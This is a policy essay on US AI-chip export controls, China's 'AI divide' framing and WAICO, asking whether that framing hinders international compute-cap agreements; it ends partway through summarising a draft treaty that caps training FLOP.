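# The AI-divide framing and international limits on dangerous AI capabilities

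## Chip controls, capability limits and the AI divide

Companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems on advanced chips, most of them American designs, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of those chips to China. Separately, people worried about AI safety have drafted agreements under which states would give up AI systems with specified dangerous abilities, such as helping a user make a biological weapon. China and many developing countries describe the chip restrictions, and sometimes AI restrictions in general, as discrimination that widens an "AI divide" between rich and poor countries. That description may fit the chip rules well but the draft agreements badly, and a good part of the dispute comes from failing to distinguish between the two.

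### Export controls, capability limits and access limits

An export control is a rule by which one state decides which foreign buyers may receive a technology, based on its destination. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the newest US chip rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who ships advanced AI chips to Brazil has needed a US licence since 19 November 2026, unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States. The United States did not need Brazil's agreement to impose this requirement, under which two identical data centres in São Paulo can face different rules because of who owns them.

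A capability limit is any rule meant to stop people from building, spreading or using AI systems with specified dangerous abilities. This section concerns limits that states would negotiate with each other. The usual example is a compute cap. Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model, and engineers measure a training run in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs. A compute cap would forbid training above a stated number of FLOP, regardless of who the developer is or where the machines are. So far, such caps exist only in draft treaties.

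Under a frontier-model access limit, a government or a developer decides who may use one of the most capable current models, or its most dangerous functions. The suspension of foreign access in June 2026 is an example. The limit can depend on users' nationality, as an export control does, or on what they want to do with the model.

In practice the categories overlap. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government issued in January 2025 and never enforced, added the weights of certain AI models (the trained numbers that make up a model) to the list of controlled exports, so it would have used an export control to limit access to models. Someone who objects to all of these restrictions together is therefore not simply confused. Still, the complaint that one country decides alone, and on the basis of nationality, applies to export controls and hardly at all to a treaty that a country is free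 to sign or refuse. A treaty can also be unfair, for instance by preserving an existing lead, but that is a different complaint and needs its own argument.

### US chip controls from 2022 to late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. BIS (2023) said it aimed to further restrict China's ability to obtain technologies to modernise its armed forces. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips began renting access to them. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, while data centres in the region sold computing time to customers in China. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing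 scheme with tiers of countries. Industry and US partners and allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

Policy towards China itself loosened for a while. A rule of 15 January in the Federal Register (2026) moved the Nvidia H200 and less powerful chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, under strict conditions. The exporter must show that American customers will not face shortages, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments of that product to customers in the United States. The rule's stated aims include maintaining "the United States' technological superiority" and ensuring that the destination country's computing capabilities do not exceed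 America's own. A safety measure would not be worded this way, so anyone who wants to present the chip controls as a contest for advantage can quote the regulation itself.

The sales started late and soon stopped. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, telling Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 to China. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation. On 17 November the company announced that it no longer ships them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that Nvidia's interim chief executive gave no reason, but Chinese limits on imports are a likely one. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved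 H200 AI Chips To China*, relaying Reuters, reports that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers and that several big internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each. But some 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong because the Chinese government, which wants to reduce the country's dependence on American technology, withheld approval for large-scale imports.

So by late 2026 China's shortage of American chips was partly its own choice. This suggests that more chips alone would not end its complaint. The complaint could still be sincere, since a government can resent a supplier's power over it and refuse the goods for that reason.

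The November 2026 rule tightened controls again by closing the rental route. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop anyone from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The rule affects companies from 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulators' measure of chip speed. That is about 570 chips at the January rule's performance ceiling, far fewer than the 10,000 that individual Chinese companies had been receiving.

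Two features of the rule affect how other countries see it. The National Law Review points out that BIS maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023, which surprised the data centres doing it. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, none of which is under an American arms embargo. BIS cites the risk that chips will leak from these countries to China, so they face restrictions because of a concern about another country.

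### What the AI divide measures

The AI divide is the gap between countries in computing power, models, data, skills and influence over AI rules. People usually describe it as a gap between rich countries and the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. These countries do not vote as one bloc.

The most quoted figures are about hardware. *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings that compiles figures from several studies, reports that only 32 countries host data centres specialised in AI, and that Africa and Latin America together have 3% of the world's AI computing capacity. About three quarters of the data-centre capacity under construction in September 2025 was in the United States. The gap in use is much narrower than the gap in hardware. In the second half of 2025,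 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used AI tools, against 14.1% in the Global South. A country can evidently use a good deal of AI without owning the hardware, but it then lacks control, because the hardware's owner can raise the price or cut off the service.

The United Nations looked at which countries have a say in AI rules and found that 118 of its 193 member states took part in none of seven major international AI governance initiatives. Hao Shinan and Liu Jiaqi, of Shanghai International Studies University, repeat the figure in an opinion article for ECNS (2026), the English-language site of China's state news service, and add that most of the 118 belong to the Global South. The figure is becoming outdated, because in July 2026 the UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every member state has a seat, though a seat gives a state only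 modest influence.

These figures establish that the gap is large, but they are much weaker evidence about its cause. Brookings attributes the gap to investment, electricity, infrastructure and skills, and does not mention export controls. A country without reliable power would gain little if the United States repealed its chip rules. Malaysia and Brazil, however, have the power and the investors and now need a licence. The argument that chip controls widen the divide is therefore strongest for a handful of middle-income countries and weak for the poorest.

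China is hard to place in the AI divide. Hao and Liu call it the world's second AI power, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) puts its core AI industries at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, about $175 billion, in 2025. Those resources put it on the rich side of the divide. But Washington limits what it will sell to China, which gives China a grievance that Zambia or Laos can recognise, and China makes full use of this in its diplomacy.

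### The framing in official words

Brookings worries about the AI divide without blaming it on restrictions. The AI-divide framing goes further and describes restrictions on AI technology chiefly as an injustice to the countries that lack the technology. China has promoted this view through a series of documents and institutions since 2023.

The series starts with the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. As Hao and Liu paraphrase it, the initiative rejects ideological lines, exclusive blocs and the use of technological monopolies as a weapon. It names no country, but coming a year after the first US chip controls, it was clearly aimed at the United States.

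In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, meaning help for poorer countries with infrastructure, training and know-how. It had 143 co-sponsors and passed by consensus, with not even the United States calling for a vote. Basu (2026), who is wary of Beijing's motives, describes the resolution in the Carnegie Endowment essay *China's Pivot on Global AI* as tying AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia also chair a Group of Friends on the subject, made up of eighty countries and UN bodies. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and countries give nothing up by supporting one on capacity-building, which helps to explain the long list of sponsors.

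The third step was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it has its seat. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is outside the UN system, although Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. According to Xinhua, the agreement commits WAICO to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", and Xi presented the founding as an answer to "the call of the Global South".

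MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian states. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that no G7 country or European Union member signed. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam followed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* now lists 38 signatories. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join in November.

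WAICO has 38 signatories, a respectable number for a body a few months old, but at least 105 of the 143 co-sponsors of the 2024 resolution have not signed. In May, before the founding, Basu doubted that developing countries would back China's new institutions, and the signatures only partly dispel that doubt. Klerk.ru mentions that WAICO will exchange experience and technology, align national strategies, and run joint research and training, none of which would give it the power to stop a member from building something.

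Beijing uses different language when the subject is chips alone. Asked about the November rule, the foreign ministry's spokesperson spoke of "typical economic coercion" and of harm to Chinese companies and global supply chains, as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry's statement, reported in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), is similar. Neither reported statement mentions poor countries. These are a big power's trade complaints, and Beijing uses the language of the AI divide mostly with audiences from the Global South. In both settings, it accuses Washington of stretching national security too far. The spokesperson did so in November, and Xi had done so in July, at the conference that opened the day after the WAICO signing, when he warned against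 "overstretching the national security concept" and called for governance that is "just and equitable".

Other governments state the framing more plainly than China does. At WAICO's first summit, an Iranian foreign ministry official called for "fair, non-discriminatory, and affordable access" to computing power and models for all countries and warned that technological restrictions deepen disparities, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran, which is under a US arms embargo, has its own reasons to say this. But he did not distinguish a chip embargo from a safety rule, and the framing could affect capability limits if others don't either. Hao and Liu come close to this position when they write that governance should start from "development, not restriction", and that for most of the Global South AI is not primarily a risk to contain.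 They also write that safety must be upheld, and WAICO's founding agreement includes the word "safe". On paper, then, the objection is to rules that a few states make for their own advantage, and it is less clear how far it extends to other rules.

One question is whether the AI-divide framing makes it harder to agree on compute caps, limits to frontier-model access, or a nonproliferation bargain. Under such a bargain, states without a dangerous technology forgo it in return for peaceful benefits and promises of restraint from the states that have it. Another question is whether China and coalitions of developing countries would accept limits with a real safety purpose if the limits came with a share of AI's benefits. No international compute cap or AI nonproliferation treaty exists, so no government has yet accepted or rejected one on the record. The evidence is indirect and comes from the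 terms of draft treaties, the fate of older treaties that faced the same accusation, and what governments have said and signed on related issues.

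## The claim that the framing obstructs agreement

People who think that talk of an AI divide stands in the way of safety agreements rely, usually without spelling them out, on four premises:

1. Under the AI-divide framing, restrictions on AI technology count as discrimination against the countries that lack it.
2. A government that has said so in public pays a price if it later accepts a similar restriction.
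3. An agreement on dangerous AI capabilities would need similar instruments, such as chip tracking, compute thresholds and unequal access to models.
4. The agreement would need the consent of governments that have used the framing.

If all four are true, the framing makes agreement harder, though not impossible, since a government can still accept the consequences of agreeing. The argument fails if the restrictions that governments have denounced are not similar to those a safety agreement would contain. No published study appears to have measured the framing's effect on any negotiation, so the evidence comes from research on military crises, drug patents and the enlargement of the European Union.

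### Two meanings of discrimination

In trade policy, discrimination usually means treating foreign companies differently based on their country of origin. The trade scholar Susan Aaronson uses the word in this sense when she warns that export controls on advanced chips could violate the trade norm of non-discrimination, whether or not the government intended to discriminate. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes a world split into AI "haves" and "have nots". The split depends on each country's willingness to side with the United States against China rather than on its wealth.

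A compute cap that applied to every developer would not discriminate by nationality. It would be discriminatory only in a broader sense, in which a rule is unjust if it leaves poor countries with less computing power than they want. The Iranian official who spoke at WAICO's summit came close to the broader sense, while Chinese documents mostly keep to the narrower one. A government that has objected only to selection by nationality can sign a uniform compute cap without contradicting itself.

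### How public words could bind a government

In political science, "framing" means choosing one description of an issue over another, which affects what people treat as relevant. If a minister calls a chip rule a security measure, people ask about weapons, but if he calls it part of the AI divide, they ask about fairness. His description constrains him later only if someone, such as his own public or other governments, punishes him for abandoning it.

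An audience cost is the support that a leader loses at home by going back on a public commitment. Researchers usually study it by describing an international crisis to survey respondents and varying what the leader does. In an experiment that Levy and colleagues published in 2015, respondents punished a president who threatened force and then backed down. They also punished a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then went in, but less severely. A government that denounces AI restrictions and then signs one is more like the president who promised to stay out, so the milder punishment is probably the better guide, though it may still be an overestimate. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, a replication of the experiment, concludes that researchers may have overstated the importance of inconsistency, or that the punishment for it may depend on the period and the context.

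These experiments concern war, which voters notice, but few voters in Zambia or Brazil are likely to know what their government once said about compute thresholds. So if premise 2 is true, the penalty must come mainly from other governments.

Frank Schimmelfennig describes how that could happen in *The Community Trap* (2001), a study of the European Union's decision to admit countries from Central and Eastern Europe. Some member states had material reasons to oppose enlargement and enough bargaining power to prevent it, yet the Union opened accession negotiations. In his account, the opponents had long said they belonged to a community of European liberal democracies, and supporters of enlargement pointed out that excluding new democracies contradicted that. The opponents could not answer without damaging their credibility as members, so they stopped objecting, although they had not changed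 their minds. Schimmelfennig calls the strategic use of such arguments "rhetorical action", and the opponents' situation is known as rhetorical entrapment.

Krebs and Jackson (2007), in *Twisting tongues and twisting arms*, treat a related idea as a form of coercion. If a speaker can leave an opponent with no reply that the audience would accept, the speaker does not have to persuade the opponent, whose private beliefs then hardly matter.

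Suppose Brazil, one of WAICO's founders, wanted to sign a treaty that let the United States and China keep models that Brazil promised never to build. Another founder could quote WAICO's language about fairness against Brazil in front of the other members, and Brazil would have trouble answering. If the treaty bound everyone equally, the same quotation would do little harm, because Brazil could reply that the treaty was fair.

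According to Schimmelfennig, governments try to escape such a trap by playing down the norm, reinterpreting it, denying that it applies, or appealing to a competing norm. Escape is harder when the norm is clear and consistent, but the norms in the AI-divide documents are neither. The 2024 resolution on capacity-building is worded in general terms. WAICO's founding agreement includes both "safe" and "fair", so a member could cite the first word to justify accepting a safety limit or the second to justify refusing one.

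Entrapment can also work in favour of a treaty, as in the European case, where it produced an agreement that powerful states had not wanted. China has told audiences in the Global South for years that it wants governance that is "just and equitable". If a proposed limit bound the United States as tightly as China and came with help for poorer countries, governments there could use China's own words to press it to agree. Premise 2 therefore gives reason to expect that the framing will make unequal agreements harder to reach, but not that it will obstruct every agreement.

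### Governments that change their language

The main objection to premise 2 is that governments drop awkward language when their interests change, and the public lets them. *Is There a Trump Effect?* reports a survey experiment from the 2016 presidential transition in which presidents faced less public disapproval for backing down if they said it was in America's interest. Even Democrats who doubted Donald Trump's credibility accepted this justification from him.

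Evidence from China supports the same conclusion. *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston, 2017) used a 2015 survey to test ways of making concessions more acceptable to the Chinese public in a hypothetical territorial dispute with Japan. Leaders might calm the public by threatening economic sanctions instead of force, invoking China's peaceful identity, pointing to the economic costs of war, or accepting United Nations mediation. American military threats, however, could make the public more hostile. Chinese citizens probably feel more strongly about territory than about limits on computing power, so if their government can back down over territory, it should be able to accept a compute cap. But the cap would be easier to accept from a UN process than under visible American pressure.

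Beijing's conduct in crises is consistent with this. *When and How China De-escalates in Crises* (Tønnesson, 2023) examines three decades of confrontations in the South China Sea and elsewhere. It argues that China tends to back down when it risks a major conflict, even while its rhetoric stays forceful. So a foreign government that judged China's flexibility by its public statements would often be wrong.

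American politicians are in a similar position, because many of them describe AI as a race that the United States must win. When Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China for a 25% fee, Senator Elizabeth Warren and others accused him of "selling out" national security (Babic and Wong 2026). The accusation was politically damaging, but his administration still issued the rule in January. Any president who signed a compute cap with China would face the same accusation, so premise 2 applies to Washington at least as well as to Beijing.

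The objection weakens premise 2 but does not fully refute it. A small drawback to signing can still decide the matter for a government that has little to gain or lose. China will judge a treaty by its effect on Chinese power, and an old speech will matter little by comparison. But a country with no advanced data centres and no prospect of building any might well refuse to sign merely to avoid embarrassment at the next WAICO meeting. Whether its refusal would matter depends on premise 4.

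### The same tools for different purposes

Premise 3 is partly true as a matter of engineering. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. Their research agenda, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes the questions of how governments could use controls on specialised chips to support a long moratorium and how they could monitor known computing power for violations. An American export official trying to stop chips from reaching China needs answers to some of the same questions.

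The two policies also share a history. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is very critical of the chip controls, traces them partly to research on "compute governance", the idea of managing AI through its hardware. Safety researchers had discussed this as a way to prevent misuse by anyone. According to the essay, the focus moved to China in 2021 and 2022, and American officials then used the idea to justify the export controls. A Chinese diplomat who knows this history has some reason to be suspicious when a safety researcher proposes chip tracking, even if the researcher has no interest in containing China.

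Some of these instruments resemble export controls more than others. Chip tracking records where chips are, and a treaty could require it in Texas as well as in Malaysia. A compute threshold can apply to everyone, though in practice it would affect only those who can afford very large training runs. Unequal access to models is closest to what governments object to when they speak of an AI divide, because some states would keep an ability that others were denied. Those governments would therefore find unequal access the hardest to accept and chip tracking the easiest, provided that the United States accepted tracking too.

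### Whose consent an agreement needs

A small group of states and territories could control the supply of new advanced chips. American companies design most of them, factories in Taiwan make the most advanced ones, and Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea hold other key positions in the supply chain. China is the only party to a deal on chip supply that would have to retract years of speeches about the AI divide. Getting the parties to agree would still take work. *A Costly Illusion of Control* notes that the US controls drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their will and that both still resist parts of them. China does not recognise Taiwan as a state, so Taiwan's part in a deal would need a special legal form.

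Countries that host large data centres also matter because a deal on the supply of new chips does not cover the machines already installed in Malaysia or the Gulf, and an inspector needs the host's permission to enter. Companies in a country outside the deal could also buy chips for a lawful purpose and resell them. The damage from one country's refusal would depend on how many chips it held, so a deal would need the main hosts and trading centres much more than all 193 UN members.

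These hosts have some bargaining power. A Carnegie Endowment essay from late 2024 draws on dozens of interviews about how widely the United States should share its AI technology. It reports a worry among supporters of generous exports that the United Arab Emirates' and India's tentative cooperation on international AI safety work "could quickly evaporate" if Washington cut their access to models and compute. The worry is plausible, but it concerns access rather than language, since India could withdraw over lost access even if nobody had ever spoken of an AI divide.

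A host's bargaining power also depends on what it can get if it refuses a deal, and at present the alternative is often China. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Saudi Arabia, which faced American restrictions on chips, invested $400 million in the Chinese company Zhipu AI. China's consent to an agreement therefore matters more than its share of the world's chips would suggest. If China joined and enforced the agreement on its own exporters, a Gulf state that refused to sign would have nowhere else to buy advanced chips, while without China the agreement would probably fail regardless of what the Gulf states did.

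Votes at the United Nations matter only for some kinds of agreement. The United States and China can sign a treaty with each other without one. If they wanted the Security Council to make the treaty's terms binding on every country, they would need nine of its fifteen votes and no veto. The five permanent members and the three elected members from Europe and other Western states make eight, so at least one more vote would have to come from an elected member from Africa, Asia or Latin America. In the General Assembly, where poorer countries have a large majority, a resolution would not bind anyone but could make the agreement look legitimate or illegitimate.

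One open question Barnett and Scher list is how international a halt would need to be, "and on what time scale". The time scale matters because better chips and training methods tend to reduce the size of data centre needed for a given ability. A deal among the United States, China and the chip makers might work for some years and then need many more members. By then, the governments left out of the first round would have a new and stronger grievance, because others would have made the rules without them.

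### Three rival explanations

One alternative explanation for the speeches and the lack of a treaty is that the framing only reflects interests and does not itself obstruct agreement. ICAS's *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI* contrasts an approach based on trusted networks and managed access with the Chinese one, which starts from development and wide participation, and describes both as rooted in strategic interests. China sells technology and seeks influence in the Global South. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called on the country to help the Global South "enhance their technological capabilities", which the Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) treats as part of a broader strategic aim of the Communist Party. If so, removing the framing would change nothing, because the interests would remain and officials would find other words for them.

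*A Costly Illusion of Control* supports a version of this explanation, arguing that American policy "has blocked" progress towards an international safety regime because no such regime can work without China. The controls would then be the cause of both the complaints and the deadlock, and observers could easily mistake the complaints for the cause of the deadlock. But the essay also contains some evidence against its own claim, because the controls evidently did not stop every kind of cooperation. It credits the series of meetings that Britain launched in 2023 with much progress over 18 months, all of it after the first chip controls, and its author saw China present its own network of AI safety organisations in Paris in February 2025.

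The framing could also be an opening bid, which would increase the concessions needed for an agreement without blocking it. A negotiator who can plausibly claim to have little room for compromise tends to get better terms. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* observes that Beijing often tells foreigners that popular nationalism limits what it can concede, although the Communist Party has extensive means of controlling public opinion. Talk of injustice to the Global South could serve the same purpose. If so, the sensible response is to ask what the other side wants, and a safety advocate who took the framing for a refusal would give up too early.

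The framing may instead help agreement by forcing drafters to offer terms that more states can accept. The best evidence comes from the dispute over drug patents at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Drug companies and their home governments had treated patent rules as a trade issue, but in 2001 developing countries presented them as a public health issue. In *Reframing the Issue* (2006), John Odell and Susan Sell explain how this coalition, without obvious power, won "significant, unexpected gains" in a declaration that WTO members adopted at Doha.

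The Doha declaration left one problem open, and the later attempt to solve it is less encouraging. Under WTO rules, a government could let a local factory copy a patented drug without the owner's permission, but mainly for its own market, so a country without factories could not import such copies. Members promised a quick solution and agreed on one in August 2003. In the following six years, countries used it once, when a Canadian company supplied Rwanda with 260,000 packs of an HIV drug. Morin and Gold (2010), in *Consensus-Seeking, Distrust and Rhetorical Entrapment*, interviewed 54 of the people involved and analysed more than a hundred press releases and open letters. They found that all the parties had publicly committed to reaching a consensus but distrusted one another. Because continuing to argue was tiring and walking out would have hurt their reputations, the parties approved a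 mechanism that participants privately called unworkable.

The WTO dispute over medicines is the closest known parallel to the AI dispute, and it suggests that talk of injustice could do damage even if governments reach an agreement, because they might sign one that avoids giving offence but restrains nobody. The useless mechanism for medicines left patients roughly where they had been, but a useless safety agreement could be worse than none if people believed it had dealt with the danger. The parallel is imperfect because the developing countries at the WTO wanted an exception to a restriction, whereas a safety agreement would mean accepting a new one.

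The four explanations lead to different expectations about a future negotiation:

| Explanation | What one would expect to observe |
|---|---|
| The framing obstructs agreement | Governments that have used the framing reject terms that similar governments accept. Delegates cite their own earlier statements as the reason. The refusals continue after the terms become equal and benefits are on offer, or the parties sign a text too weak to matter. |
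| The framing only reflects interests | A government's position follows its chip imports, data centres and ties to China or the United States, whatever it has said before. Its language changes soon after its interests do. |
| The framing is an opening bid | Complaints come with specific demands and are loudest before the bargaining starts. They fade once an offer is on the table, and the same governments then sign. |
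| The framing helps | Drafters replace one-sided terms with mutual ones after complaints from poorer countries. More states join, and the resulting rules work in practice. |

Governments' actions so far offer only weak evidence. China complains to the United States about trade and to the Global South about inequality, which fits the explanations based on interests and bargaining better than the idea that its own rhetoric constrains it. Most co-sponsors of the 2024 resolution have not joined WAICO, so supporting the language evidently did not oblige them to join. However, joining a Chinese-led organisation is quite different from accepting a limit, and nobody has yet proposed a binding limit to these governments.

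People who blame the rival American language have the same gap in their evidence. The development-technology article *Why We Must Move Past US-China AI Cold War Binary Thinking* (Vota, 2025) draws on work by Yujia He and Richard Heeks to argue that talk of a US-China "AI Cold War" undermines cooperation on research and regulation. This may be true, but here too the language could simply reflect existing interests.

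### The refused chips

A thought experiment can separate the complaint about discrimination from other complaints. Suppose a Brazilian company orders 20,000 advanced chips to train a very large model at a data centre in São Paulo, and the sale is blocked. In one version, a licence officer in Washington refuses the sale because the chips might leak to China. In the other, Brazil and the United States have both signed a treaty that caps the FLOP used to train a model, and the treaty's inspectors block the sale because the planned training run would exceed the cap. They also block an identical order from a company in Texas.

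The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* offers three arguments that one-sided chip restrictions are unjust, and the second version affects each differently. One is that trade should offer fair gains to everyone who takes part. This argument counts strongly against the licence officer, because the Texan competitor can buy the chips that the Brazilian company cannot. Under the treaty neither can buy them, so most of the complaint disappears. The remaining complaint is about timing. American companies may have trained powerful models before the treaty came into force, and a cap that applied equally to everyone from then on could preserve their lead. The essay's own example shows that equal rules can still be unfair. Strict patent rules apply to all WTO members, but they are fair between rich countries and unfair to poor ones.

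The complaint is that the United States alone controls access to the technology, and people elsewhere have to live with its decisions. That is true of the licence rule, in which Brazil had no say. But Brazil negotiated the treaty and could have stayed out, so the complaint fails against the treaty if Brazil had a real choice. If Washington had threatened to cut off all chip sales to countries that refused to sign, Brazil's signature would be little evidence that it agreed freely, and the complaint would survive in a weaker form.

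The essay also argues that computing power is becoming a basic economic input, like energy or water, and that countries which depend on each other should share such resources fairly. The treaty does little to address this complaint, since Brazil is as short of computing power as before, whoever made the decision. But the complaint now supports a demand for help in getting chips and no longer an objection to the cap itself, because a Brazilian hospital or bank could use plenty of chips without training anything near the threshold.

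The treaty also gives Brazil predictability, which has little to do with how many chips it receives. BIS can change its licensing criteria next month, as it has repeatedly done, and Brazil can only protest. Under a treaty, Brazil could point to a written rule and appeal. *Patents and pills, power and procedure*, a study of the WTO dispute, concludes that clear multilateral rules cannot make up for a country's weakness but can reduce some of the resulting vulnerability. For a middle-sized country, predictability might be worth more than a larger supply of chips that Washington could cut off at any time.

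If Brazil protested against the treaty as loudly as it had against the licence officer, its real objection would probably have been about scarcity or bargaining, and it would have called this discrimination because the word was convenient. If Brazil objected only to the timing of the cap and the need for help, negotiators could deal with both. But the experiment works only if the inspectors really block the order from Texas. If the treaty exempted an American government project on grounds of national security, nearly all of Brazil's original complaint would return and would be justified.

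## Whom a compute cap would bind

In the thought experiment, the treaty that blocked both the Brazilian and the Texan order had equal terms by assumption. An actual proposal can cap everyone's training at the same number of FLOP and also put two governments in charge of the cap. Answering only yes or no to whether such a proposal discriminates would leave out most of what a government needs to know.

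### Four tests of discrimination

A restriction on AI technology can be unequal in four ways, and each suggests a question that one can answer by reading the rule:

1. Does the rule name countries, so that the same purchase or training run is lawful in one place and unlawful in another?
2. Does it bind the countries and companies that are already ahead?
3. Does it freeze an existing lead, by letting some keep what it stops others from getting?
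4. Do the countries it binds have a say in changing it?

In the narrow sense used in trade policy, a rule discriminates only if it names countries. A rule that names none can still preserve the lead some countries already have, and a country can object to having no say even when the decisions are fair.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, officially the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, sorted countries into tiers with very different exceptions and quotas. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025), its worldwide licensing scheme covered exports of advanced chips, re-exports, and transfers within a foreign country. Close American allies could buy chips more or less freely, while countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could buy almost none. Most other countries,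 including Brazil and India, each had a quota for the total computing power they could import. Identical data centres in Germany and Brazil would therefore have faced different limits.

The rule did not limit how large a model an American company could train at home. It limited what foreigners could obtain. This would still have burdened the leaders somewhat, since chip makers would have lost sales and developers would have needed permission to send the weights of their most advanced unpublished models abroad.

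The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) described the aim as "responsible diffusion", and a quota does let some chips through. But it fixes one country's supply while American companies can keep buying as many chips as they like, so the American lead can grow every year rather than just freeze.

Foreign governments had no vote on the rule, but they could send comments until 15 May 2025, the day exporters would have had to start complying. BIS abandoned the rule that month but promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The governments that had protested gained no right to be consulted about the replacement. The framework fails all four tests, and it was accurate to call it discriminatory.

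### A draft agreement to cap training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a very different design in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Artificial superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think that building it with anything like today's methods could cause human extinction, and they want a halt that might last for decades. They would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose limiting the computing power used to train it.

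The draft sets three thresholds. The right-hand column of the table shows how long 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take to reach each one.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 7 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | 7 days to 2 years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | More than 2 years |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban | More than 73 days |

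For a run in the monitored band, the developer must give inspectors access to all its training code and data and may use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the facility, must approve the run in writing before it starts. The draft also allows exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses considered safe, some of which could go above the cap.

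A limit on FLOP can't be enforced if nobody knows where the chips are, so the draft also regulates hardware. It measures clusters in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing speed of one H100. Within 120 days, each member state must find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and place it in a declared facility under monitoring. It must update its register of these clusters every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice before any AI chips move, and wait for approval. Owners keep their chips, and large data centres can stay where they are, but a small cluster may have to move into a bigger facility, where its owner would use it remotely.

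An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, runs the agreement. It appoints the head of a technical body, and each of the two governments can veto that body's decisions. The head can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it. Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that the rules may have to change quickly, which gets harder with every government that has to agree. The council can admit new members, and it can invite other states to its debates without giving them a vote.

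The proposal mainly offers states without frontier developers continued access to AI chips. Members may own chips and run existing models on them under supervision, and chip sales between members are normally approved. Non-members normally can't buy chips, although they could still rent computing power in member countries unless the members stopped that too. The authors also mention security and access to AI infrastructure as ways to encourage countries to join, and economic sanctions where stronger incentives are needed. The council's members would pay the regular budget, so Zambia would not have to pay for the technical body. But Zambia already has most of this access to chips, whereas some other proposals promise poorer countries a share of AI's benefits.

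### Why 16 chips

The figure of 16 comes from a calculation about cheating. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second when it works with 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many, 1,978 trillion, with less precise 8-bit numbers. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so Scher and colleagues assume that they run at 50% of their top speed. The largest cluster that could escape monitoring would then perform:

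16 × 1,978 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

Reaching the cap would take:

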